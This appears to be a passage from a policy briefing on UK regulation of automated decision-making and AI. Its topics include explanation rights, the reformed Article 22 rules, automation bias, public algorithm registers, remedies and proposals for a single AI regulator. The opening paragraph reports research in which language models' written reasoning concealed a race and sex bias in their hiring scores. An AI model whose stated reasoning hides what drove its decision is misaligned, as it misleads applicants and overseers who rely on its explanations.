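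The firm could also ask a language model to explain its own score, but the explanation may leave out factors that affected the score. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave language models CVs that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race and sex. In realistic hiring scenarios, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants, yet the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. The researchers found it by comparing many results. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may therefore learn more from the software's average scores for men and women than from an explanation of their own score.

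Some reasons can be given without explaining how the model works internally. If the recruitment firm told the software to deduct points for career gaps, the firm can disclose that instruction.

In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that a customer refused a mobile phone contract was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An Austrian operator had refused her the €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SmarterArticles notes that neither the algorithm nor a description of every computational step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. UK courts do not have to follow the judgment but may take it into account.

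*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, suggests a stricter rule for public services. Parliament could prohibit a system if its engineers cannot explain how or why it made an error. This would protect people from decisions that nobody can explain, but it might also rule out an accurate medical tool because its engineers cannot explain its rare mistakes.

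### What UK law now requires

Until 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally prohibited organisations from making a decision *solely* by automated means if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. It allowed exceptions if the person explicitly consented, a contract made the automated decision necessary, or another law authorised it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer can now usually automate the rejection of a job applicant without the applicant's consent, relying instead on its own legitimate interests.

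In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them put their side of the case
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision.

Stricter rules remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Suppose the shop manager's CV says she spent a year recovering from cancer. The supermarket could automate a decision based on that information only if it had her explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

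The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new rules, on 31 March. It covers most organisations, while police and intelligence services follow similar rules in another Act. Software that only applies a rule set by a person is outside the scope, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An employer that automatically rejects drivers without a licence would probably not be covered. A person also set the cut-off of 70, but a model produces the score, so the supermarket could hardly rely on this exception.

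The same decision can be significant for one person and trivial for another. Inside Privacy gives the example of freezing a bank account. The ICO's draft advises organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently identify who would be seriously affected.

The ICO planned to finish the guidance in 2026 and then write a statutory code of practice, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming, so organisations have been working under the new law for ten months without final guidance.

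### What the Committee would strengthen

The Committee wants clearer law so that the safeguards work in practice, and stronger UK GDPR rules against the misuse of automated decision-making. It says the "mere presence" of a person in the process is not meaningful involvement or intervention. Involvement comes before the decision and determines whether Article 22C applies, while intervention is the review that somebody can ask for afterwards.

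The Committee's principle on human involvement is already largely law. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and the ICO has long warned against token checks. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations do not apply the principle consistently. Repeating it in an AI Bill would achieve little unless the Bill also specified what a reviewer must do.

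The bigger weakness is that the safeguards don't apply at all once a person is properly involved in the decision. The shop manager can contest the decision under Article 22C if software rejects her automatically, but not if a hiring manager considers her CV properly and gives great weight to the score of 58, even though the score may be why she didn't get the job. In that case, she can still ask for a copy of her data and bring a discrimination claim.

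Parliament could close this gap by extending the safeguards to decisions that software strongly influences. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person made the final decision, although it covers only certain high-risk uses. The TUC's draft AI bill would give employees and jobseekers a similar right. They could ask, within three months, for a free written explanation of how a harmful high-risk decision affects them personally. This would create more paperwork for employers, including those whose managers already read every CV.

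Ministers could also act without an AI Bill. Article 22D lets them make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could require more from reviewers or declare that a fairly light check is enough.

### Why a human in the loop may change nothing

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine, either by missing a problem it did not flag or by following its advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. David Leslie, the Queen Mary professor, warned the Joint Committee on Human Rights that users of language models might become "overcompliant" with the models' recommendations.

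Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of error in 1999 with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

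Experts do this too. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 main suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

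In the experiment closest to the shop manager's case, Kyra Wilson and colleagues in 2025 asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one racial group, participants followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters and no real job depended on their choices, but the result is a serious problem for any employer that relies on managers to catch biased scores.

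However, when Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands, they found that people deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving identical advice. They tested 605 members of the public, then 904 more, and then 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary. The findings suggest that people may defer to advice in general and not especially to machines. The shop manager would still be harmed if a manager deferred to a biased score, whichever explanation is right.

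Adding human review to good software can also make decisions worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Where software is more accurate than the reviewer, review needs a justification other than accuracy, such as a person's ability to hear about unusual circumstances and take responsibility for the result.

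### What counts as meaningful involvement

A reviewer needs to understand the system and have real authority to override it, according to Stevens & Bolton's account of the ICO's draft. Routinely approving its results is not enough. The reviewer also needs time. Checking 1,000 rejected CVs takes a manager under three hours at ten seconds each, but about 83 hours at five minutes each. An employer that bought the software to save time has a reason to prefer the shorter review.

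In 2019 the ICO suggested looking for reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its results. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes that decisions approved by such reviewers may legally count as solely automated. The agreement rate alone is weak evidence, because a good reviewer will usually agree with a good system. An employer could learn more by slipping 50 deliberately wrong scores into the manager's work. If the manager corrected only five, the employer would know the review was not working.

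Giving the reviewer an explanation may not help. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Having the manager assess the CV before seeing the score might work better, but it would lose much of the time the AI saves.

### The register of government algorithms

The public sector already has a transparency scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Public bodies use its template to publish what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it and how it affects decisions. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. One record describes a Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency tool that helps choose which MOT garages to inspect, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency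 Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

The government launched the standard in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that it would become compulsory for central departments. In January 2025, the Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records. The number had risen to 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared on the OECD's website in 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

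The register's completeness is hard to judge because nobody has published an independent count of the tools that belong on it. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by December 2025 departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified, giving "a full picture" of central government services. But this covers only tools identified by March 2025 and excludes arm's-length bodies, the public agencies that work at some distance from ministers. These bodies must also publish records, and officials began a campaign in July 2025 to help public bodies do so.

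Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that the public sector has more than 1,500 AI contracts, worth £3.35 billion. This suggests that the register shows only a small part of the sector's use of AI. The number of contracts is not a count of missing records, however, because one contract can cover several tools and many tools have no direct effect on the public.

Councils and police forces are mostly encouraged, but not required, to take part, although many of the Committee's concerns are about policing. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows public bodies to withhold information that might prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people cheat the system. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its records. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) points out that no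 outside body reviews or verifies the records.

The UK is not unusual in lacking comprehensive and legally enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions, which found that none had them. The Committee's proposal would make disclosure a legal requirement and extend it to private companies. It would also reach people whom a register does not, such as a benefit claimant who could read every published record and still not know whether a tool had been used on their claim.

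### Ways to challenge a decision

Someone who suspects that software treated them unfairly can start by asking the organisation that used it for an explanation and the data it holds on them. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* notes that the organisation owes the explanation even if it uses another company's tool. However, it may not be able to give a good one. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* observes that under EU law the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. A supermarket that hires through a recruitment firm has the same difficulty if only the firm knows how the scoring works. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to make information flow along the supply chain would help more than another duty on the supermarket.

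A person who is not satisfied with the answer can complain to the regulator. Complaining is free, but the regulator cannot award compensation and, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023, does not have to decide the merits of every complaint. Critics accused the regulator, then the ICO, of ignoring thousands of complaints and called its new approach a "digital bin" (Computer Weekly, *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, 2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same powers to protect people's data (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

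Courts can award compensation for breaches of data protection law, but an individual's loss is often much smaller than the cost of suing. Combining claims is difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users because it needed separate proof of damage for each person. As a result, software may slightly harm a very large number of people without any of them suing.

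Decisions by public bodies are sometimes easier to challenge. A person whose benefits are stopped can ask for the decision to be reconsidered and then appeal to a tribunal, which looks at their entitlement afresh, so they can win without explaining the algorithm. But they cannot appeal in this way against being selected for a fraud investigation, and software often makes that selection. They might be able to seek judicial review, but they must normally start the claim promptly and within three months. An organisation can take up to three months to answer a complex request for personal data, so the evidence may arrive too late.

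### Who should have to prove discrimination?

One written submission to the inquiry proposed reversing the burden of proof. This would go further than the Equality Act, which shifts the burden only after the claimant has proved facts that suggest discrimination. The Supreme Court confirmed that requirement in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the case of a Black postman who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company. It also confirmed that the tribunal did not have to count the lack of evidence from the recruiters against Royal Mail.

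The shop manager could easily fail at this stage, because she knows that she was rejected but not how the software scored anyone else. Under a full reversal, she might need to show only that the supermarket had used AI to reject her. The supermarket would then have to produce test results or lose the case.

Employers could fairly reply that it is hard to prove that software never discriminates. Measures of fairness can conflict, so a system can pass one and fail another. Differences can also appear by chance. An employer that compares 20 groups using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance should expect about one false alarm even if the software is fair. Small employers may not have data on applicants' ethnicity or access to the supplier's tests. Some would settle weak claims because defending them would cost more, and others would go back to human recruiters, who can be just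 as biased and leave fewer records.

A narrower rule would meet many of these objections. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the company disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence. An AI Bill could similarly shift the burden of proof to an employer or developer that had not tested its system for bias or refused to reveal the results. The ordinary rule would still protect an employer that had tested properly and shared its evidence, and the shop manager could at least see how women with career gaps had scored.

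## Does the UK need a single AI regulator?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to create a single, independent regulator for AI. At least 13 UK regulators already deal with some part of AI, but none oversees all of it. There is a good case for a central body to supervise the companies that develop AI models, because most existing regulators have little power over them. The case for letting it take over regulation in medicine or finance is much weaker, since the regulators there know their industries and already have strong powers.

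### Thirteen regulators and a voluntary forum

The figure of 13 regulators comes from Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Some cover one industry, as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does for banks and insurers. Others enforce one area of law across the economy, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which has since become the Information Commission.

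UK regulators' responsibilities for AI overlap. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because it has learned to mark down people from her ethnic group. The Financial Conduct Authority can look at how the bank treats its customers, the Information Commissioner's Office at how it used her data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission at the discrimination. She has to work out which of them to approach.

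Existing regulation also has gaps. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that he could not immediately think of anything that Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC all failed to cover, but he later said he knew of no UK organisation that regulates lawful disinformation aimed at adults. When Alex Sobel asked about AI agents and about who regulates software that infers people's emotions, William Malcolm of the ICO answered only the part about agents. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had earlier told members that the UK regulates AI only incidentally, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

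Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, thought social security was less well regulated than health. She said that the tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and that in 63% of those cases the claimant had not left permanently. Some had flown out of the UK and come home across the Irish land border, so the data did not show their return. Bad data seems to have caused these mistakes more than AI did. But benefits software, unlike the riskier medical devices, is not checked by a specialist regulator before it is used.

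Four of the regulators, Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which was formed in July 2020. They share knowledge, study new technology together and advise businesses whose products concern more than one of them. The forum has no enforcement powers of its own. The EHRC is not a member, but it has worked with the forum on a project about fairness in AI. In 2021 a Lords committee called the DRCF "a small step" and worried that it lacked a robust way to settle conflicts between regulators, according to IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*.

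Breeze thought four members was about right because a larger group is harder to coordinate. Four regulators form six pairs that need to keep in touch, while 13 form 78. This is an argument for a central body, which could deal with each of the 13 directly.

### What the regulators said about powers, expertise and money

Sir Desmond Swayne asked the three witnesses whether they needed more resources, technical expertise or statutory powers. Malcolm was the most satisfied with his powers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the ICO new investigative powers to compel witnesses and to make a company pay for an outside expert's technical report on its system. Malcolm accepted that there were unresolved questions about regulating foundation models. The ICO has about 1,000 staff and gets most of its money from a fee on organisations that handle personal data.

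Ofcom has tried to keep up by recruiting. Breeze said it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. It regulates an estimated 150,000 online services, or about 2,500 for each AI specialist. Ofcom's powers mostly apply where companies deploy AI in sectors it oversees, so it relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI) for knowledge of the models themselves.

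The EHRC's main problem is money. Stephenson said the government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum the EHRC needed to carry out its legal duties, and had frozen it since. She called the freeze a 35% cut. If that is right, the EHRC would need about £26 million to buy what £17.1 million bought in 2012. A small increase was due in the next financial year. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future AI needs with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

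In 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, or about £770,000 each if split equally among 13 of them. The Commons science committee said this was not enough in its report that year, *Governance of AI*.

Regulators have an interest in saying they need more money, but a frozen budget is easy to verify, and its effects are plausible. An Uber Eats courier could not log on to work because, Stephenson said, facial recognition software was worse at recognising Black faces. The courier could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. With less money, the commission can support fewer people like him, however strong its legal powers.

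None of the three regulators asked for a single AI regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti told them that the Committee had received a lot of evidence in favour of an AI-specific body, and compared AI with medicines. Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, which affects every industry, and said the question was still being debated. If ministers created a coordinating body, he would want it to leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Stephenson's first priority was proper funding for existing regulators, with extra regulation where gaps remained. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a "super-regulator", but their answers were more cautious.

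### The proposed regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to establish the new body in law, so that it does not depend on a minister's goodwill. People could take concerns about AI to the body, which would monitor harms and risks, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish organisations that broke the rules. Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market. It would presumably also enforce the new duties on due diligence and prior approval.

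A central contact point would have helped the Uber Eats courier, who, according to Stephenson, struggled partly because he did not know where to complain. It would also reveal patterns that individual employers would miss. If 50 people complained about 50 employers that all used the same recruitment software, each employer would know of only one complaint, but a central body could notice that the software was faulty. But a body that only forwarded complaints would not help much if the regulator receiving them had no money to investigate.

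Withdrawing a system is harder than refusing to approve it, because people may already depend on it. A supermarket can go back to having staff read CVs, but a hospital might need months to replace software that prioritises urgent scans. The regulator would therefore need powers to order gradual withdrawals, and emergency ones in the most dangerous cases. Companies would need a right of appeal, because an order could put them out of business.

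Sobel said the regulator should "set policy" as well as enforce it. This could cause a dispute with ministers, who normally set policy and answer to Parliament for it. A regulator can reasonably use a code to settle technical matters, such as how to test recruitment software for bias. But how much bias to tolerate in return for faster hiring is a political choice, and voters cannot remove a regulator that gets it wrong.

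The EHRC's experience also shows that a law does not guarantee independence. Ministers were able to weaken it without changing its legal status, by not raising its budget. Open Rights Group's proposed watchdog would be independent of both government and industry, adequately funded and accountable to Parliament, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). A levy on AI companies is one way to pay for it. Ofcom and the FCA already charge the firms they regulate, which gives them a steadier income than the EHRC's.

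### How it could share the work

The Committee complains that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", but it does not propose abolishing any existing regulator in its press release. A new AI regulator would have to share the work with the existing ones, and Parliament would have to decide which one leads when two could both act.

UK competition law offers a precedent. The CMA enforces it across the economy, while Ofcom, the FCA and several others can enforce it in their own sectors. They agree which of them will take a case, and only one may pursue it at a time, so a company does not face two competition investigations into the same conduct. The CMA can take over a case if necessary.

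Under this model, the medicines regulator would lead on software that analyses medical scans. The AI regulator would lead on recruitment products, which have no sector regulator, and on foundation models, which many sectors use. If the rejected shop manager complained, the Information Commission could examine how the supermarket used her data, and she could still take her discrimination claim to a tribunal. The AI regulator would investigate whether the recruitment firm had tested its product for bias, a check that almost no one is currently responsible for making.

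### What would happen to AISI?

The government created AISI in 2023 from a taskforce that had £100 million in initial funding, nearly six times the EHRC's annual budget. AISI has some of the state's best AI experts but no legal powers. The Committee gives AISI its own section in its report. In its press release, the Committee criticises the voluntary arrangement and proposes giving enforcement powers to the new oversight body, but does not say whether AISI would join that body, advise it or receive powers of its own.

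In 2024 the Commons science committee reported that AISI had been unable to access some models for testing before release, and wanted the next government to name the developers responsible (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). Kanishka Narayan claimed in 2026 that AISI's access was unmatched, which suggests that it has improved. Developers could still withdraw that access if AISI's findings became inconvenient.

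Putting AISI on a statutory footing could simply prevent a future minister from closing it. Parliament could also give it a right to test models, or a power to stop their release. Only the power to stop a release would make AISI a full regulator.

Some people fear that developers would share less with AISI if it could punish them. Aviation addresses a similar problem by separating investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence, but it investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. AISI could likewise have a legal right to inspect models and pass its findings to a separate regulator. Developers might still be less open, knowing that a bad result could delay a release, but they could no longer refuse the test.

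AISI can already influence ministers. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs AISI's warning that companies are now using AI to build their next models. Advice like this can lead to a new law, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that is about to launch.

### "Guardrails for growth" and the most advanced models

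The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, held the first hearing of its own AI inquiry on 13 October. Members heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Four weeks later they agreed *Guardrails for growth*, the first report in a planned series.

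Both committees concluded that voluntary testing is not enough and that someone needs a legal power to intervene before release. But they began with different dangers, and the table shows how this affected their proposals.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All kinds, with duties that depend on risk | Mainly the most advanced models, including open-weight ones |
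| Main concerns | Discrimination, privacy and lack of remedies | Cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
| Before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Access to models, safety evidence and a power to stop release |
| Who sets the limits | Parliament sets principles and bans; the new body writes codes | Government decides acceptable risks, accountable to Parliament |
| AISI | Criticises its lack of statutory power | Wants its voluntary cooperation and access to talent protected and strengthened |

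The business committee says more about how a regulator would find out what developers are doing. It notes the lack of, among other things, compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on models that developers use internally, and adequate protection for whistleblowers. A human rights regulator would benefit from all of these measures, because it cannot act on problems that companies keep secret.

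The business committee's summary lists the missing powers without saying which body should hold them. A body that could inspect models, demand safety evidence and halt a release would in practice be a regulator for advanced models. AISI could take on that role, but the committee stresses in the same summary that AISI "is not a regulator" and wants to preserve its current cooperation with companies.

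The committees differ most about who should make the final decisions. The business committee wants ministers, advised by experts, to decide which risks society should accept. This suits decisions about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because they depend partly on secret intelligence. It suits human rights less well because the government is a major user of AI, and a minister who wants software to find benefit fraud should not also decide how many innocent people it may wrongly accuse.

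Like AISI, a regulator limited to the most advanced models would rarely examine the software used in recruitment or prisons. A witness told the Committee in October 2025 that ministers had described their promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to Parliament's transcript. The business committee partly recognises this problem, since it also suggests a digital rights framework with protections and remedies.

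A single regulator with a specialist division for advanced models could combine the two plans. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute sees merit in leaving everyday uses to sector regulators but thinks the most advanced models may need more central oversight, which suggests splitting responsibilities by type of risk. With two separate regulators, a foundation model that employers used to screen CVs could need clearance from both.

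### A coordinating office

A cheaper option is a central office that coordinates regulators but cannot fine anyone. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond has put forward a private member's bill to create such a body, called the AI Authority. It would look for gaps between regulators, encourage them to take consistent approaches and accredit independent auditors. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* describes a stronger central body with its own regulatory authority, which would lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and make sure other regulators had enough money for their AI work.

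Ireland is trying something similar. Its National AI Office is meant to support the country's other AI regulators and was due to be operating by August 2026. An Irish parliamentary committee wanted to ensure that the office had enough independence, money and technical experts, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*.

The UK has tried a weak central body before. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, concluded that the country "does not need a new AI regulator" (IT Pro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*). It supported plans to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation an independent statutory adviser to the government and regulators. Ministers never carried out those plans, and in 2024 they renamed the centre and kept it inside a government department. An office without a basis in law would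 also risk being denied independence.

Coordination would help most when a regulator has the power to act but has missed a problem or does not know that another regulator is investigating it. It would not help if no regulator had the power to stop a recruitment firm from selling biased software.

### Stronger sector regulators

Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the Lords in June 2026 that he did not support a single AI regulator and that existing regulators should apply common principles (Hansard, 2026). In the same debate, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden said the only question about regulation across sectors was when it would come.

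A Lords committee proposed a version of Harper's approach in 2024. It wanted to give some regulators new powers to investigate and impose sanctions, with central teams to support them, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. This approach could start quickly and would keep decisions with people who understand each industry.

Finance is a good test of whether existing regulators can handle AI, because its regulators are large and well funded. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the FCA and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about AI risks in finance, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI (HFW's *AI in financial services*). Money and sector knowledge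 had therefore not been enough to produce clear rules. But a new AI regulator would not necessarily do better, since it would still need the FCA's knowledge of bank lending.

### Duplication, delay and lost expertise

The maker of a diagnostic tool could need two approvals for one product and receive conflicting instructions from the two regulators. Parliament could prevent this by treating the medicines regulator's approval as sufficient, provided that its checks covered discrimination and privacy as well as medical safety. Without such a rule, duplication would be a serious drawback of the Committee's plan.

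Delay is harder to avoid. The government proposed an online harms regulator in 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the first major duties on platforms took effect in 2025. That took six years even though Ofcom already existed. The Building Safety Regulator, which Parliament created after the Grenfell Tower fire, is a closer comparison because developers need its approval before they build high-rise flats. It was supposed to decide applications for new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many took more than six months, partly because it lacked specialist staff. An AI regulator could easily face similar delays with software that changes every month.

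Supporters can reply that ministers could give the EHRC a bigger budget and ask the DRCF to admit it while Parliament debates a bill. A new regulator could also begin with a short list of high-risk uses and add more as it recruits staff.

Opponents also fear that a central regulator would know a lot about AI but little about hospitals, schools or banks. It might also hire away Ofcom's 60 AI specialists. But the present system spreads scarce specialists even more thinly. If 13 regulators each wanted 60, they would need 780. At £100,000 a year each, a team of 60 would cost the EHRC £6 million, more than a third of its budget. A shared central team that lent its experts to the other regulators would be far more realistic, and those regulators would still supply the knowledge of each industry.

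### Capture by industry or by ministers

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery if officials rely on companies for information, share their assumptions or hope to work for them later. The danger is considerable in AI because a few companies have much of the expertise and pay far more than a regulator can.

In 2024 a Lords committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", SCL reported. The committee recommended stronger governance in regulators and the technology department to reduce the risk of capture and "groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

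Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan what safeguards were in place. The case shows how closely government and the leading AI companies can be connected, although it is not an example of regulatory capture, because ARIA does not regulate anyone.

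A single regulator would give lobbyists one target, but companies can also exploit having many regulators. Elizabeth Denham, then the information commissioner, told parliamentarians that better information-sharing and compulsory audits would stop companies from "running one regulator against another", according to Computer Weekly. The EHRC, with its £17.1 million budget, is also a much easier opponent for a large technology company than a well-funded central body would be.

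Ministers can also put pressure on a regulator, even one that is legally independent, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In January 2025 the CMA's chair left after the government decided that the authority should do more for economic growth, and ministers appointed a former head of Amazon's UK business as interim chair. An AI regulator might face similar pressure if it delayed a product that ministers wanted.

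American writers disagree about how to deal with political pressure. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes several commissioners, perhaps five, because a group brings more perspectives to a decision. He also sees a good argument in principle for making them independent of the president, but doubts that the US Constitution now allows it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. But an auditor has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them, so a regulator might still need to appoint the auditor.

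No UK constitutional rule prevents Parliament from protecting commissioners from dismissal, so it can avoid a few of the legal obstacles that Sunstein faces. It could give commissioners fixed terms, let a select committee veto the choice of chair and require commissioners to disclose their meetings with companies. It could also make senior staff wait before joining a developer. A long wait would reduce the risk of capture but put off some of the engineers the regulator most needs to hire.

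## Would such a law hold back innovation, and could it bind foreign companies?

An AI Bill would probably delay some products and cost small developers proportionately more than large ones, though most of the evidence for this comes from privacy law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks its plan is compatible with economic growth. UK law can bind foreign companies that sell in the UK, but they could choose not to sell there.

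### The case against the Bill

When James Drayson of Locai Labs gave evidence in January 2026, his company had raised £1 million in total. If a recruitment software start-up had the same amount and spent £100,000 a month, mostly on staff, a six-month wait for regulatory approval would use up £600,000 before its first sale. A large rival could cover its costs during the wait with revenue from existing products. Investors might therefore prefer an American start-up that could sell its software as soon as it worked.

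These losses are easy to overlook because nobody counts the products that companies never build. Delay can also harm the people the Committee wants to protect. If the software discriminates less than the managers who now read CVs, a six-month delay exposes applicants to more discrimination during that time.

Two days after the Committee published its report, Synthesia, a British company that makes videos with AI-generated presenters, warned that "sci-fi" fears could lead to badly designed rules (Koopman, 2026, *British AI firm Synthesia warns 'sci-fi' fears risk choking UK tech*). This is a reasonable criticism of a ban on artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition, but it has much less force against a duty to test recruitment software for bias, which is a familiar problem.

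The EU has had the same argument. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. The EU later delayed those rules.

### The Committee's reply

The Joint Committee on Human Rights devotes about a page of its report to whether regulation stifles or supports innovation. It mainly argues that duties would rise with risk, so most products would face few of them. The committee adds in its press release that avoiding unjustified burdens would let UK companies innovate.

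The Joint Committee on Human Rights also says that its plan need not compromise AI's contribution to growth "where it can be done safely". That condition implies that the Bill would stop some profitable uses. The Committee quotes a witness saying that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights". This is a moral position, and a minister who shared it would still want to know how much the Bill would reduce growth.

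Supporters of a law also argue that businesses invest more readily when they know the rules. Lord Holmes of Richmond told the Lords in June 2026 that growth and public trust both required a cross-sector AI law, and that innovators and investors needed one as much as citizens did, according to Hansard. But until the codes of practice proposed by the Committee appeared, developers would have to guess what counted as an "unacceptable risk", much as European companies did while they waited for technical standards. Parliament could avoid this uncertainty by starting each duty only after the regulator had published the relevant code.

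### What the companies said

Meta and Microsoft gave evidence to the Committee on 25 February 2026, more than six months before it published its proposals, and neither company opposed regulation. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that people will not use technology they do not trust and that strong regulatory frameworks increase trust (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript, 2026).

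Sir Desmond Swayne asked both witnesses for their top two recommendations. Badanes wanted "interoperable risk-based obligations" for high-impact and high-capability systems, along with labels showing where online content came from. Her first recommendation is close to the Committee's scheme. "Interoperable" suggests that a company's work to comply with one country's rules should also count in another. Rob Sherman of Meta wanted governments and companies to develop technical tests together, and he wanted policies that encourage more representative training data.

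Neither witness endorsed prior approval or a single regulator. Sherman praised the UK for relying on agencies that know their sectors. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked who should be responsible if a chatbot's bad advice harmed somebody, he said the legal framework was for Parliament to decide.

Badanes thought the bigger problem with conflicting national rules was that they might fail to reduce the risks. Of the cost, she said, "we are big companies; we will figure it out." That suggests Microsoft could cope, but it also supports the objection that complicated rules favour large companies.

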